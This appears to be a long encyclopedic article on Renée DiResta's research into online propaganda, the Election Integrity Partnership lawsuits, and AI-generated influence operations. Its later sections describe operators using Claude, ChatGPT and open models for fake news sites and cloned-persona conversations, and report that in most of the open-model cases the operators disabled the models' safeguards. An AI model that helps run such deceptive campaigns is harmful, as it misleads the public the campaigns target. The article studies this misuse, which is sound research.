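# Renée DiResta on AI-generated propaganda and the information ecosystem

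## DiResta's work and her account of how propaganda spreads

Renée DiResta (born 1981) is an American researcher who studies how propaganda and rumors move through social media. Before that, she spent seven years as a derivatives trader and worked in venture capital and startups. The first online fight she analyzed was one she had joined herself, over a 2015 California bill to end personal-belief exemptions from school vaccination. In 2018, at the request of both parties' leaders on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, she led a study of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that posed as Americans online. A second study, on Russia's military intelligence service, followed a year later. According to her website, she joined the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research center on the abuse of online platforms, in June 2019. She was its technical research manager until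 2024. She is now an associate research professor at Georgetown University and a contributing editor at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

Much of her work at Stanford concerned influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to sway the opinions of a target audience. A platform such as Twitter would remove the accounts behind an operation (a takedown) and then often pass the data to outside researchers, who worked out what the accounts had posted, whom they had impersonated and whether anybody had paid attention. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) counts more than 70 analyses of takedowns and operations between 2019 and 2024. They covered networks linked to Russia, China and Iran, and one run by Pentagon contractors. The team also watched for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video on request.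 Media that such models make or alter are called synthetic media.

DiResta usually prefers the word "propaganda" to "disinformation". In an interview with Molloy in *The machinery of modern propaganda*, she reserved "disinformation" for deliberate, coordinated campaigns to deceive, and added that these often contain nothing explicitly false, only material that someone has framed or twisted to serve a purpose. So her theory is less about the accuracy of individual posts than about who spreads a story and why.

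### The argument of *Invisible Rulers*

She set out the theory in *Invisible Rulers: The People Who Turn Lies into Reality* (2024). The title comes from Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations, who wrote in 1928 that "invisible rulers" control the destinies of millions. Bernays meant publicists and other backstage persuaders, and he approved of them.

The book starts from two older channels of information. *Invisible Rulers*, a Children's Hospital of Philadelphia review with the same title as the book, describes them as a local rumor mill and a national propaganda machine. Anyone could take part in the rumor mill, but a rumor rarely traveled far. Only people in power could run the propaganda machine, which reached a whole country. Social media joined the two, so a story can now start with nearly anyone and reach nearly everyone. In DiResta's account, the interaction of influencer, algorithm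 and crowd determines which stories spread that widely.

Influencers supply the stories, and they tend to win followers by seeming authentic and relatable rather than by knowing their subject. The Bulwark's *Influencers, Bullshitters, and How We Lost a Shared Reality*, the fullest of the reviews, lists some of DiResta's types: Entertainers, Explainers, Besties, Idols, Gurus, Reflexive Contrarians, and the Perpetually Aggrieved. Many of them present themselves as outsiders speaking truth to an elite, but DiResta argues that they are a new elite. According to KQED's *How Influencers and Algorithms Undermine Democracy*, they are motivated by profit at least as much as by ideology. The profit motive also lets followers steer the influencer, who supplies more of the harsher version of a message if followers reward it. DiResta calls this "audience capture."

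Platforms use ranking and recommendation algorithms to select which of the stories each user sees, and they tune these algorithms to hold attention. DiResta saw the effect early, when she joined anti-vaccine groups on Facebook to study them and the site went on to recommend groups about the flat Earth, Pizzagate (a conspiracy theory about a child-abuse ring in a Washington pizzeria) and QAnon. Jonathan Rauch, reviewing the book in The UnPopulist's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex*, quotes her view that every way of ordering a feed, even newest-first, involves value judgments. She therefore does not think a platform could escape the problem by switching to a neutral setting.

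The crowd then reworks what it receives and sends it back. DiResta described the sequence to Molloy as "click, contribute, commit". A post on a rising topic appears in someone's feed. The person reposts it or adds their own version, which goes out to friends who trust them, and taking a side in public makes them hold the belief more firmly. She takes this idea from Jacques Ellul, a French theorist of the 1960s, who held that propaganda works best when it invites people to take part. The algorithm counts all this activity as interest, and the influencer sees it as demand. The activity also misleads onlookers, because a small group that posts constantly can make its position look far more popular than it is, an effect known as the majority illusion. DiResta told Molloy that in the vaccine fight, the parents who agreed with her vaccinated their children, got on with their lives and "didn't make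 content about it."

If the cycle repeats often enough, it produces what DiResta calls a bespoke reality, the separate set of accepted facts that an online community builds for itself. Her slogan for the process is "if you make it trend, you make it true." But The Bulwark's reviewer points to passages where she says that influencers mostly gather, select and reinforce what their followers already think, and that it is very hard to establish what changes anyone's mind. The reviewer concludes that most of the blame must then fall on the crowd, which gets the nonsense it wants. That is a fair reading, and it makes the theory more modest than the book's subtitle, since influencers and algorithms then sharpen and organize beliefs more than they implant them.

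### One rumor, followed through

DiResta's best worked example came after the book, in her July 2026 essay *Keep the Cat Memes Flowing*. It follows the claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets.

The Springfield rumor began in September 2024 or shortly before as a fourth-hand story in a local Facebook group, much like a traditional rumor. End Wokeness, a large right-wing account, then posted a screenshot of the story beside an unrelated photograph of a man carrying a dead goose. The post drew millions of views, and within days other big accounts and several Republican politicians, including Ted Cruz and Jim Jordan, were spreading the broader story. On September 9 JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, repeated the claim as fact, although Springfield's city manager had already told Vance's staff that it was baseless. The next day Vance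 acknowledged that the rumors might turn out to be false but urged supporters to "keep the cat memes flowing". In a presidential debate that evening, Donald Trump said that immigrants in Springfield were eating dogs and cats.

Then people went looking for proof. The activist Christopher Rufo offered $5,000 for verifiable evidence. YouTubers combined interviews from the town with unrelated footage and AI-generated images. Vance's campaign gave *The Wall Street Journal* a police report from a woman who had suspected her Haitian neighbors when her cat, Miss Sassy, disappeared. The cat turned out to be in the basement, and the woman apologized to the neighbors. Meanwhile, schools, hospitals and government buildings in Springfield, along with officials' homes, received more than thirty bomb threats.

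The mayor and the governor, both Republicans, rejected the story early on. Their corrections seem to have had some effect. A *Washington Post* poll several weeks later found that most Ohio voters did not believe the claim, though among Republicans 42% thought it true, 29% thought it false and 26% were unsure. DiResta argues that by then its literal truth no longer mattered much. Vance had told CNN that he was willing to "create stories" to make the media notice Americans' suffering, and he cast the fact-checkers as people who cared about cats but not about the damage from immigration. A follower could stop believing the story about the cats and still see Springfield as a symbol. DiResta therefore considers "misinformation" the wrong frame for such episodes, though she insists that facts exist and that nobody was eating the pets.

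The case fits her account, though the evidence is incomplete. She can name the influencers and describe the crowd, but for the algorithm she has only a count of views, which doesn't show how many came from recommendations and how many from followers sharing the post. The poll measured only belief in the claim, so it doesn't show whether the story changed anyone's opinion of immigration.

Generative AI plays a minor role in the Springfield case and, judging by the reviews, has little place in the book. The Bulwark, Rauch and the left-wing site ZNetwork each discuss the book's argument at length but report no claim about AI. In the later interview with Molloy, DiResta said that generative AI can "manufacture unreality" and can also give people an excuse to deny what is real. Her forecasts about machine-written propaganda appear in other writings. Her account of how influencers, algorithms and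 crowds spread propaganda does not depend on AI, because synthetic images spread through the same three as real photographs.

### Objections to the book

Most of the American cases in *Invisible Rulers* come from the political right or from causes it took up: the claim that Trump had won in 2020, the resistance to Covid vaccines, and the campaign against researchers such as DiResta. A reader commenting beneath The UnPopulist's review complained that she had answered legitimate critics by concentrating on a few bad actors and had inflated some possibly sloppy journalism into a sinister plot. DiResta argues that propaganda spreads the same way whatever the party. In the Springfield essay she writes that the incentives operate on the right as much as on the left, and she faults the more than a thousand public-health professionals who argued in June 2020 for treating protests they supported differently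 from other large gatherings. She says that her team expected most attempts to discredit the 2020 vote to come from foreign actors, but found that most came from the sitting president and his circle. This is a reasonable defense of her choice of cases, but it gives less support to her claim that the two sides are alike, because she doesn't trace any left-wing rumor from start to finish as she does the one about the cats.

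ZNetwork's reviewer, writing from the left, makes nearly the opposite objection, that she lets established institutions off lightly. DiResta praises *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), in which Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argued that corporate media shape opinion in the interests of the ruling class, but she holds that social media have since "democratized" the distribution of information. The reviewer calls this absurd, arguing that business elites and politicians still control what gets amplified and that only the forms have changed. The objection has some merit, because the algorithm in her own scheme belongs to a company that tunes it for revenue. She can answer the broader charge that she indulges the powerful by pointing to the Observatory's report on the Pentagon's covert accounts. The Bulwark's reviewer also notes that she never assumes the old order's centralized lies were better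 than the thousands of small ones that replaced them.

Critics also find her remedies thin. Rauch approvingly quotes her call for "a new civics", in which citizens learn how the system works and build healthier norms, and The Bulwark's reviewer sums up her conclusion as "the solution lies with us". ZNetwork finds this too vague because she praises the critical-thinking lessons of the 1930s without explaining how the public would come to practice them. The reader who commented under Rauch's review saw a contradiction in spending 300 pages on the danger of bespoke realities and then proposing to give users more control over their feeds, which might isolate them further. DiResta concedes in the book that nobody yet knows whether that control would help or make things worse. The complaint that she relies on personal responsibility is only half right, since she also asks platforms to change their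 ranking systems and slow viral posts.

### The Election Integrity Partnership

Part of the book concerns a story that cast DiResta as the villain. In 2020 she helped lead the Election Integrity Partnership, which the Observatory ran with researchers at the University of Washington, the analysis firm Graphika and a laboratory of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Its analysts, mostly undergraduates, tracked rumors about voting and opened a case file, or "ticket," for each one in ordinary project-management software. Outsiders, including election officials, civil society groups, government offices and both political parties, could send tips. When a post appeared to break a platform's rules in a significant way, the analysts sometimes passed the ticket to the platform.

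The partnership's accusers saw this as government censorship by proxy. They argued that American officials, who may not suppress lawful speech, had a university do it for them. Shellenberger (2023), a journalist who had worked on the "Twitter Files" (internal documents that Elon Musk opened to selected writers after buying the company), told Congress that emails showed that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had created the partnership. His colleague Matt Taibbi, in Racket News' *Big Brother is Flagging You*, quoted one such email from July 2020, in which Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council wrote that "we just set up an election integrity partnership at the request of DHS/CISA". (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent.) RealClearInvestigations (2023) quoted DiResta on "unclear legal authorities" and "very real First Amendment questions", and presented the partnership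 as a way around them. A companion article by RealClearInvestigations (2023) went through individual tickets. In one, an election official reported a tweet about faulty voting machines as false, and CISA asked whether Twitter had taken it down, which it had.

Mike Benz, who had spent a few months at the State Department under Trump, claimed that the government had "deputized" the partnership to censor 22 million tweets, a number that was often repeated. In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, published documents that in her view showed another agency, the State Department's Global Engagement Center, using the partnership to reach domestic speech. The center's job was to counter foreign propaganda.

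DiResta's reply to Rogers, *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation* (2026), rests on the tickets, which a House committee had made public in 2023:

| | DiResta's figures |
|---|---|
| Tickets within the project's scope | 639 |
| Tips from the Global Engagement Center | 15 |
| of these, naming a foreign state outlet or proxy | 13 |
| of these, raised with platforms | 9 |
| Reported links on which platforms took no detectable action | 65% |
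| Links labeled | 21% |
| Links removed | 13% |
| Links soft-blocked | 1% |

She writes that none of the 15 tips asked for anyone's removal. The 22 million figure was the partnership's post-election count of all tweets in the most viral rumors, a measure of how far the rumors had spread. The partnership never sent those tweets to Twitter.

Her case on scale is overwhelming. InfluenceWatch, a conservative reference site, says the partnership flagged 4,800 links. Thirteen percent of that is a little over 600 removals, some 35,000 times fewer than 22 million. Still, 600 removals matter, and DiResta sometimes overstates her case when she discusses them. In *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026), she writes that platforms, when they acted at all, "overwhelmingly" just added a label. By her own percentages, more than a third of the actions were removals, though she says these were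 almost entirely threats of violence, phishing and fake official accounts.

The accusers have a stronger case about the partnership's origins. Poynter (2022) reported that the idea came from four Stanford students who were interning at CISA, and that the partnership took shape in consultation with the agency. The partnership says that lawyers in the Trump administration approved the arrangement. A government agency was therefore clearly involved from the start, whether or not "created" is the right word. The case that the agency controlled what followed is weaker. CISA told PolitiFact that it does not censor and that platforms make their own decisions, and the platforms' inaction on 65% of the links supports that account. DiResta also denies saying that the partnership's purpose was to "get around" the legal problems, a statement that a federal judge attributed to her in 2023. In RealClearInvestigations'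 article, the quoted words describe a gap in the government's powers, and the writer added the claim that the purpose was to evade the law.

Rogers's strongest evidence is ticket 556, about leaked video calls in which left-wing activists and federal employees discussed the aftermath of the election. The Global Engagement Center's analyst wrote that a possible connection to Americans prevented any further investigation, and passed the material on. The office does appear to have handed over what it could not pursue itself, and RealClearInvestigations found a similar ticket about an Instagram video of a poll worker. DiResta answers that the analyst had come across the tweets while looking for foreign amplification, and reported three days later that Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was spreading the same claims. Two tickets of this kind may show that the office was nearing the limits of its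 mandate, but they are poor evidence of a censorship program.

The charge of partisanship is harder to settle. InfluenceWatch found no evidence of collusion with the government but says that most of the flagged links came from right-of-center sources. Either bias or an election in which one side spread most of the rumors would produce that pattern. Comparing similar claims from both parties would help distinguish the two explanations. The newsletter Public reports that Democrats made equivalent claims of fraud without sanction, and DiResta's totals do not help with that comparison.

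### The end of the Observatory and *Hines v. Stamos*

The accusations led to congressional subpoenas and, in May 2023, to a lawsuit. America First Legal, founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued DiResta, her Observatory colleague Alex Stamos, Stanford and others on behalf of Jim Hoft, who runs the website The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against Covid restrictions. The plaintiffs also attacked the Virality Project, a smaller successor that had studied vaccine rumors.

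DiResta writes that Stanford spent millions of dollars on the legal defense but still closed the Observatory. Molloy describes the center as "effectively shuttered" in 2024, when DiResta lost her job there and its election research stopped, but according to DiResta's own site, Stanford wound it down in 2025. Most likely its work ended in 2024 and the center itself closed the following year. DiResta blames the lawsuits, the subpoenas and political pressure. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), which is at least as hostile to the plaintiffs as she is, attributes the closure to the litigation.

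Judge Terry Doughty dismissed the suit on July 1, 2026, although in 2023 he had sharply restricted federal contacts with social media companies in a related case, *Murthy v. Missouri*. He ruled mainly that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to trace the injury to the defendant. Doughty had allowed the plaintiffs to search the defendants' records for such a link. Hines appeared in only one ticket, which an analyst had marked as out of scope, and no document showed anyone reporting her posts to a platform. Nineteen tickets contained Gateway Pundit material, and the partnership flagged some of it, but in one instance Facebook had labeled the post hours before the flag arrived. Twitter suspended Hoft's account in February 2021, months after the election project had finished its monitoring, and the records showed no connection between the two. In passages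 of the opinion that Techdirt reproduces, Doughty also wrote that Facebook had its own moderation policies and motives.

Hines appealed and lost again on November 24, 2026. In *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, which quotes the ruling at length, DiResta (2026) reports that Hines's remaining argument was about timing. The Democratic National Committee had sent the partnership a list of more than 200 pages and posts, including one of Hines's posts, and Facebook acted against her page a day later. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected the argument because Facebook had not touched the post on the list and the records contained no communication about Hines between the partnership and the company. Her lawyers suggested that evidence might exist in chat messages they had never requested, and the judges replied that a mere possibility is not evidence.

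Both courts ruled on jurisdiction, and the dismissal was without prejudice, so neither decided whether an arrangement like the partnership could violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court had also ruled on jurisdiction in *Murthy* in 2024. It said many of Doughty's earlier findings appeared "clearly erroneous", but Goldman's *Plaintiffs Lack Standing to Sue Over Government Jawboning* explains that it rejected the claims for lack of standing and did not decide whether officials had pressed the platforms too hard.

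## How generative AI changes the production of propaganda

DiResta's early forecasts about machine-written propaganda, from 2020, grew out of her work on Russian military intelligence. In January 2018, CounterPunch, a left-leaning American site, reported that one of its freelancers, "Alice Donovan", appeared to be a persona invented by Russian agents. DiResta's team found similar personas in Facebook data that the Senate committee gave to Stanford in 2019. The agents had plagiarized articles from real publications and used real people's photos for the profiles, so an investigator could search for a paragraph or a face and find the original.

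In *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite*, her September 2020 essay in The Atlantic, DiResta predicted that AI would remove these clues. OpenAI had released a test version of GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text it receives, and she used it to write parts of the essay. Until then, she argued, human labor had limited every operation. By 2016, China's paid commenters were posting an estimated 450 million comments a year, but this took a very large number of people. With a model, operators far less capable than the Russian government could produce fake opinion pieces and tweets, and the supply would become "essentially infinite". She expected readers and platforms to shift from judging individual posts to examining who was behind the account.

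DiResta worried more about AI-generated text than video, and had made that case the same summer in a Wired essay, "AI-Generated Text Is the Scariest Deepfake of All". A faked video of a president attracts scrutiny, but a few sentences under a news story usually don't, and a propaganda operation needs thousands of such comments. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the Risks of Language Model Deepfakes to Democracy* quotes her prediction that "the war between fakers and authenticators will continue in perpetuity."

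The same article also gives a reason to doubt that cheap text alone would change much, based on findings from DiResta's own project. The Election Integrity Partnership had reported that verified influencers and media figures contributed most of the misleading content around the 2020 vote. Fake accounts are expensive and risky to maintain, so a propagandist might do better to pay pundits than to build bots. This objection fits DiResta's theory, in which influencers matter a great deal.

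### The 2023 threat analysis

DiResta returned to the subject in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023), a report written with researchers from OpenAI and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The report drew on a workshop of 30 experts held in October 2021. It covers only text because researchers had studied text less than images and video, machine-written text is especially hard for readers to recognize, and access to language models was spreading quickly.

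The report uses researcher Camille François's framework for disinformation, which separates a campaign's actors, behavior and content. For actors, the report predicts that lower costs will attract more propagandists, and more varied ones, and that propaganda-for-hire firms will become more important because those that automate their writing can undercut competitors that don't.

Under behavior, campaigns grow larger, and expensive tactics such as testing messages on several platforms become cheap. New tactics also emerge, most notably chatbots that argue with one person at a time and adapt as they go. Under content, propagandists who know little of the target's language or culture can write more convincingly. Their messages also become harder to discover, because investigators often catch operations by their copied-and-pasted text and a model can word every post differently.

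Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful to propagandists but much less sure how. They did not know whether operators would invest in their own models, whether governments would agree on norms against such use, or when easy-to-use tools would reach people with no technical training. OpenAI largely settled the last question by releasing ChatGPT some weeks before the report appeared.

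### What a machine-written post costs

Much of this depends on the claim that models make propaganda cheaper. Micah Musser, one of the report's authors, examined that claim separately. The reasoning in Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, comes down to a short formula:

**cost per usable post = (generation cost + human review cost) ÷ share of outputs usable**

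The division accounts for waste. If only one draft in four is fit to post, the operator pays for four drafts to get one.

Musser took his figures for human labor from press reports about Russian troll farms, which paid workers $1.41 to $9.53 an hour for 5 to 25 posts in that time. At those rates, a human-written post costs 44 cents on average. He put the cost of generating a draft with AI at about one cent, and assumed that a person could produce and check drafts 2 to 10 times as fast as they could write posts from scratch.

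Suppose an operator pays a worker $5 an hour, and the worker can either write 12 posts or check 60 AI drafts in an hour. These numbers are invented, but they fall within Musser's ranges. A post the worker writes costs 42 cents. An AI draft costs 1 cent to generate and 8.3 cents to check, for a total of 9.3 cents whether or not it is usable.

| Share of drafts usable | Cost per usable post | Compared with writing by hand |
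|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93 cents | more than twice as expensive |
| 25% | 37 cents | 10% cheaper |
| 50% | 19 cents | 55% cheaper |
| 75% | 12 cents | 70% cheaper |

Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of values and got similar results. On average, the model began to save money when about a quarter of its drafts were usable. When three quarters were usable, it cut costs by about 67%, or more than $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts. A campaign of that size is large but plausible, since he estimates from Twitter's takedown data that several governments had each posted millions of covert tweets by the end of 2021.

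Almost all of the remaining cost is the reviewer's time. Even if generation were free, the post in the bottom row would still cost 11 cents. An operator who posts everything unread pays about a cent per post but has to accept the bad drafts. Musser thought this might suit a campaign that only wants to distract people. DiResta pointed out to him that some Egyptian and Saudi networks had already automated much of their output by posting verses from the Quran, so a language model would have improved their posts without saving them much money.

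The formula covers only writing. Musser notes that fake accounts can cost more to build and maintain than the posts cost to write, and in 2023 language models did little to reduce that expense.

### Junk, fraud and propaganda

People who sell clicks care about the same costs, and they quickly adopted the new tools. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Log cabins were the most common theme, followed by children, wood carvings and Jesus. The median Page had 81,000 followers. One unlabeled picture of a kitchen was among Facebook's most viewed posts of the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions. An image of Jesus as a crab, captioned "Made it with my own hands!", received 209,000 reactions. Many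 commenters seemed not to realize that the images were synthetic, and some congratulated a child in one of them on their painting.

The researchers found the Pages by searching for captions that many of them repeated, following connections between Pages, and watching what Facebook recommended to them. They identified AI-generated images from mistakes, such as a statue with three hands, and from long runs of pictures in one style. These methods are more likely to catch careless operators. In the preprint, DiResta and Goldstein acknowledge that the sample is not representative and that their approach will become unreliable as image models improve.

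They suspect that Facebook's algorithm supplied much of the audience. Posts from sources a user wasn't connected to rose from 8% of main-feed views in mid-2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. This is better evidence about the algorithm than DiResta has for the Springfield rumor, but it covers all unconnected posts, not just AI-generated ones.

According to DiResta and Goldstein, spammers and scammers adopted generative AI early because new tools let them profit from new tricks before platforms respond. The Macedonian teenagers who ran fake American news sites in 2016 profited from a similar delay. Several older Pages in the sample posted more once image generators became available, and switched from links with clickbait titles to striking pictures.

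Junk, fraud and propaganda can all use the same picture of a log cabin, but they differ in what the operator wants. The operator of a junk Page wants attention, usually to send visitors to a website full of advertisements. A fraudster wants money or personal details, and may offer to sell the cabin's plans or some product that doesn't exist. A propagandist wants to change what the audience believes or does. The Facebook study covers junk and fraud, so its enormous view counts don't show that AI-generated propaganda attracts an audience.

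The categories overlap in practice. Some operators took over existing Pages, including a touring band's former Page that gained about 300,000 followers in a week under its new name. Operators could use such an audience for almost any purpose. The researchers didn't interview them and often couldn't tell what the purpose was. Some of the Pages ran political ads, though the study found no demonstrable manipulation by them.

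### What operators do now

A leak from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, offered an early look at a propaganda business that had adopted AI. It became public in August 2025 through Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University (not the Josh Goldstein who writes with DiResta), and DiResta discussed the documents with them on a Lawfare podcast that October. The leak ran to 399 pages, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that gathers millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates fake personas. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* adds that the company used AI models such as DeepSeek to map networks of people and spread narratives favorable to Beijing. The company and its clients presumably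 still chose the targets and the political line.

Much of this is GoLaxy's description of itself, and companies exaggerate. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, write only that GoLaxy "claims" to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military, and Defense One (2025) reported no public confirmation that the government controls it directly. One campaign discussed on the podcast concerned the Hong Kong protests of 2020, when GPT-3 was new and few people had access, so that campaign almost certainly didn't use a comparable model. The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build and sell, but weaker evidence of what its system achieved.

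Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a closer view because the operators were using its product. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence cases from the period between December 2025 and August 2026. One was traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Claude wrote articles for about 70 fake local news sites and rewrote real journalists' stories with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. People set up the sites and the accounts that promoted them, and chose the slant to suit whoever was paying.

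A single operator in Bangladesh ran a similar but smaller business, producing fake Bengali news that favored the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. Claude wrote at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories, as well as descriptions that other models could turn into pictures. The operator chose the party line, the rural audience and the "hot and aggressive" tone. After that the process needed little supervision, and ordinary software scheduled the finished videos.

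Anthropic linked the third case to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators used an AI agent, a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. They gave it roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist so it could copy his style, then had it hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. People kept control through an approval committee, and correctors and managers reviewed the material.

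In each of these cases, people decided what to say and left most of the writing to AI. Some operators also gave it office work. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic had Claude draft employment contracts for a radio station, score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire. Iranian state institutions used it for campaign plans and doctrine manuals. The 2023 report listed seven likely changes, none of them about managing people, which is a large part of a propaganda office's work.

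Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they show what is possible more than what is typical. It reports that most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement.

The most automated campaigns so far used models that no company could switch off. In The New York Times on September 18, 2026, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that operators in Iran, China and Israel had built agents on freely downloadable Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated the messages. People chose the audience and the cause, and in most cases disabled the models' safeguards.

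According to a reprint of the Times story, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary residents of American cities, posted memes against the Republican Party and attracted nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of the year. Investigators traced two campaigns to private Israeli companies. One of the companies, IntelEye, ran thousands of accounts that discussed Israel's national elections, some for Benjamin Netanyahu and some against him. Most of this comes from unnamed American officials and security researchers, who also called the campaigns crude. But Meta had independently described the same development in August, writing of automated systems that produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention".

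Musser's cost model helps explain why the operators chose open models. If an open model produces usable text 90% as often as a closed one, and both do so more than half the time, even ideal monitoring by the closed model's owner adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign, because the operator would switch to the open model if monitoring added more. Once AI agents open and run the accounts themselves, automation also begins to reduce the cost of that work, which Musser's formula left out.

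### How the forecasts held up

The predictions about actors have been the most accurate. One person in Bangladesh now does work that used to require a newsroom, and companies in France, Turkey and Israel have sold or run campaigns that depend on AI. But the trade existed before generative AI. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a Chinese system in which private firms have become an integral part of censorship, surveillance and propaganda. It attributes the system's growth to the Communist Party's need for more capacity than its own institutions had. Automation probably strengthened firms that already had customers.

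AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that generative AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities", and that distribution was always the bottleneck. The first claim seems right for the fake news sites, since a staff of hack writers could have produced the same articles for more money. It is less convincing for the cloned activist. A human impostor could have held those conversations too, but the 2023 report had predicted one-to-one persuasion because a model makes it affordable with many people at once. The claim about distribution is harder to answer. Agents can open a thousand accounts without giving any of them an audience, and in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

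Her 2020 prediction that sources would become untraceable has not come true for the operations that investigators know about, though this evidence would not include an operation that left no traces. Models did make it easier to avoid repeated wording, and several operators asked Claude to remove the signs of machine-written text. But Anthropic linked the parts of the French network through their shared hosting, the dates its accounts appeared, and nearly identical articles that its sites published within three minutes of one another one morning. AI companies can also see some operations while people are still drafting the material, which nobody could do when the writers worked in a troll farm.

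AI makes a nearly "infinite" supply of propaganda possible, but it isn't clear that operators are flooding platforms with it. The European Union's diplomatic service examined 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025 and found AI in 27% of them, according to VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the company Two Six Technologies, found that Russian and Chinese accounts on X halved their volume of posts between 2024 and 2026. The operators were not widely using agents to open accounts, and preferred to reuse old ones. This finding covers one platform and two countries, so it doesn't contradict the Times, and a count of known fakes will miss the most convincing ones. Even so, at least some of the largest operators appear to have chosen to post less, contrary to what DiResta expected in 2020.

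## Whether AI-generated propaganda reaches and persuades people

DiResta's rule is that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. Effort is what an operation produced, such as accounts, posts, articles and videos, and impact is what it changed in its audience. Platforms can count accounts easily, so they tend to report mostly effort when they announce takedowns.

Her clearest example predates ChatGPT. In October 2022 Twitter removed six networks that were targeting the American midterm elections, three of which it linked to China and three to Iran, and gave the data to outside researchers. DiResta reports that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets (84%) received no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements. Real Americans dominated the conversations the networks were trying to enter.

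Likes are a crude measure because people read and sometimes believe posts they never like, and fake accounts can like one another. The percentage also gives equal weight to posts that fail and posts that spread widely, though a propagandist may need only one to spread. Her comparison with the surrounding conversation, which the networks barely affected, is the stronger part of her case.

In August 2026 X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. According to DiResta, 200 of them, or one in a thousand, were posting about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and the strain that data centers put on the grid. Because the announcement came during a heated national argument over data centers, readers could easily infer from the larger number that China was behind much of the opposition. Neither number is evidence that anyone read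 the posts. DiResta adds that a platform's technical data may place a network in China without establishing who ran it or whether the government directed it.

OpenAI had found a China-origin campaign on the same subject. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and produce code for automating logins, and reports no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully.

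### The rule applied to AI

DiResta first applied the rule to AI at length in June 2024, after OpenAI published its first report on influence operations that used its models. The report covered five networks, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. In MIT Technology Review's *Propagandists are using AI too*, she and Josh Goldstein argued that AI made propaganda cheaper but was "not a magic bullet", because somebody still had to distribute it. Without help from an algorithm or an influencer, a campaign was often "just tweeting into the void". They thought real people with large followings had far more potential than AI-powered fake accounts, which was why China sometimes secretly hired such people.

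DiResta and Goldstein also warned against exaggerating the threat. If voters come to believe that there is a troll behind every post, or that a weak foreign campaign cost their candidate the election, the warnings themselves damage trust in elections. But they still wanted companies to pay attention to small operations, which can build an audience if left alone. They pointed to a network in Bangladesh that Meta had just removed, which had 3.4 million followers across 98 pages.

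In her October 2026 Lawfare essay, DiResta accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but she still leaves open whether they influence public opinion.

### How far the operations spread

OpenAI has tried to answer part of that question by rating operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company. The scale runs from 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for content that leads to a policy response or other concrete action. A 4 means the content has crossed into mainstream media, and a 5 means prominent people have amplified it.

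| Operation | Main channel | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The five networks in OpenAI's first report, 2024 | Mostly social media | 2 or lower |
| A China-origin campaign against the United States | Articles in Latin American media | 4 |
| Iranian "Bogus Bylines", comments | Social media | 2 |
| Iranian "Bogus Bylines", articles | Small and medium news sites | 4 |
| Russian "Dark Clark" | Fake email, then press coverage | 5 |

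The 2024 ratings come from Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. The last three come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), which describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that hid behind invented organizations and journalists.

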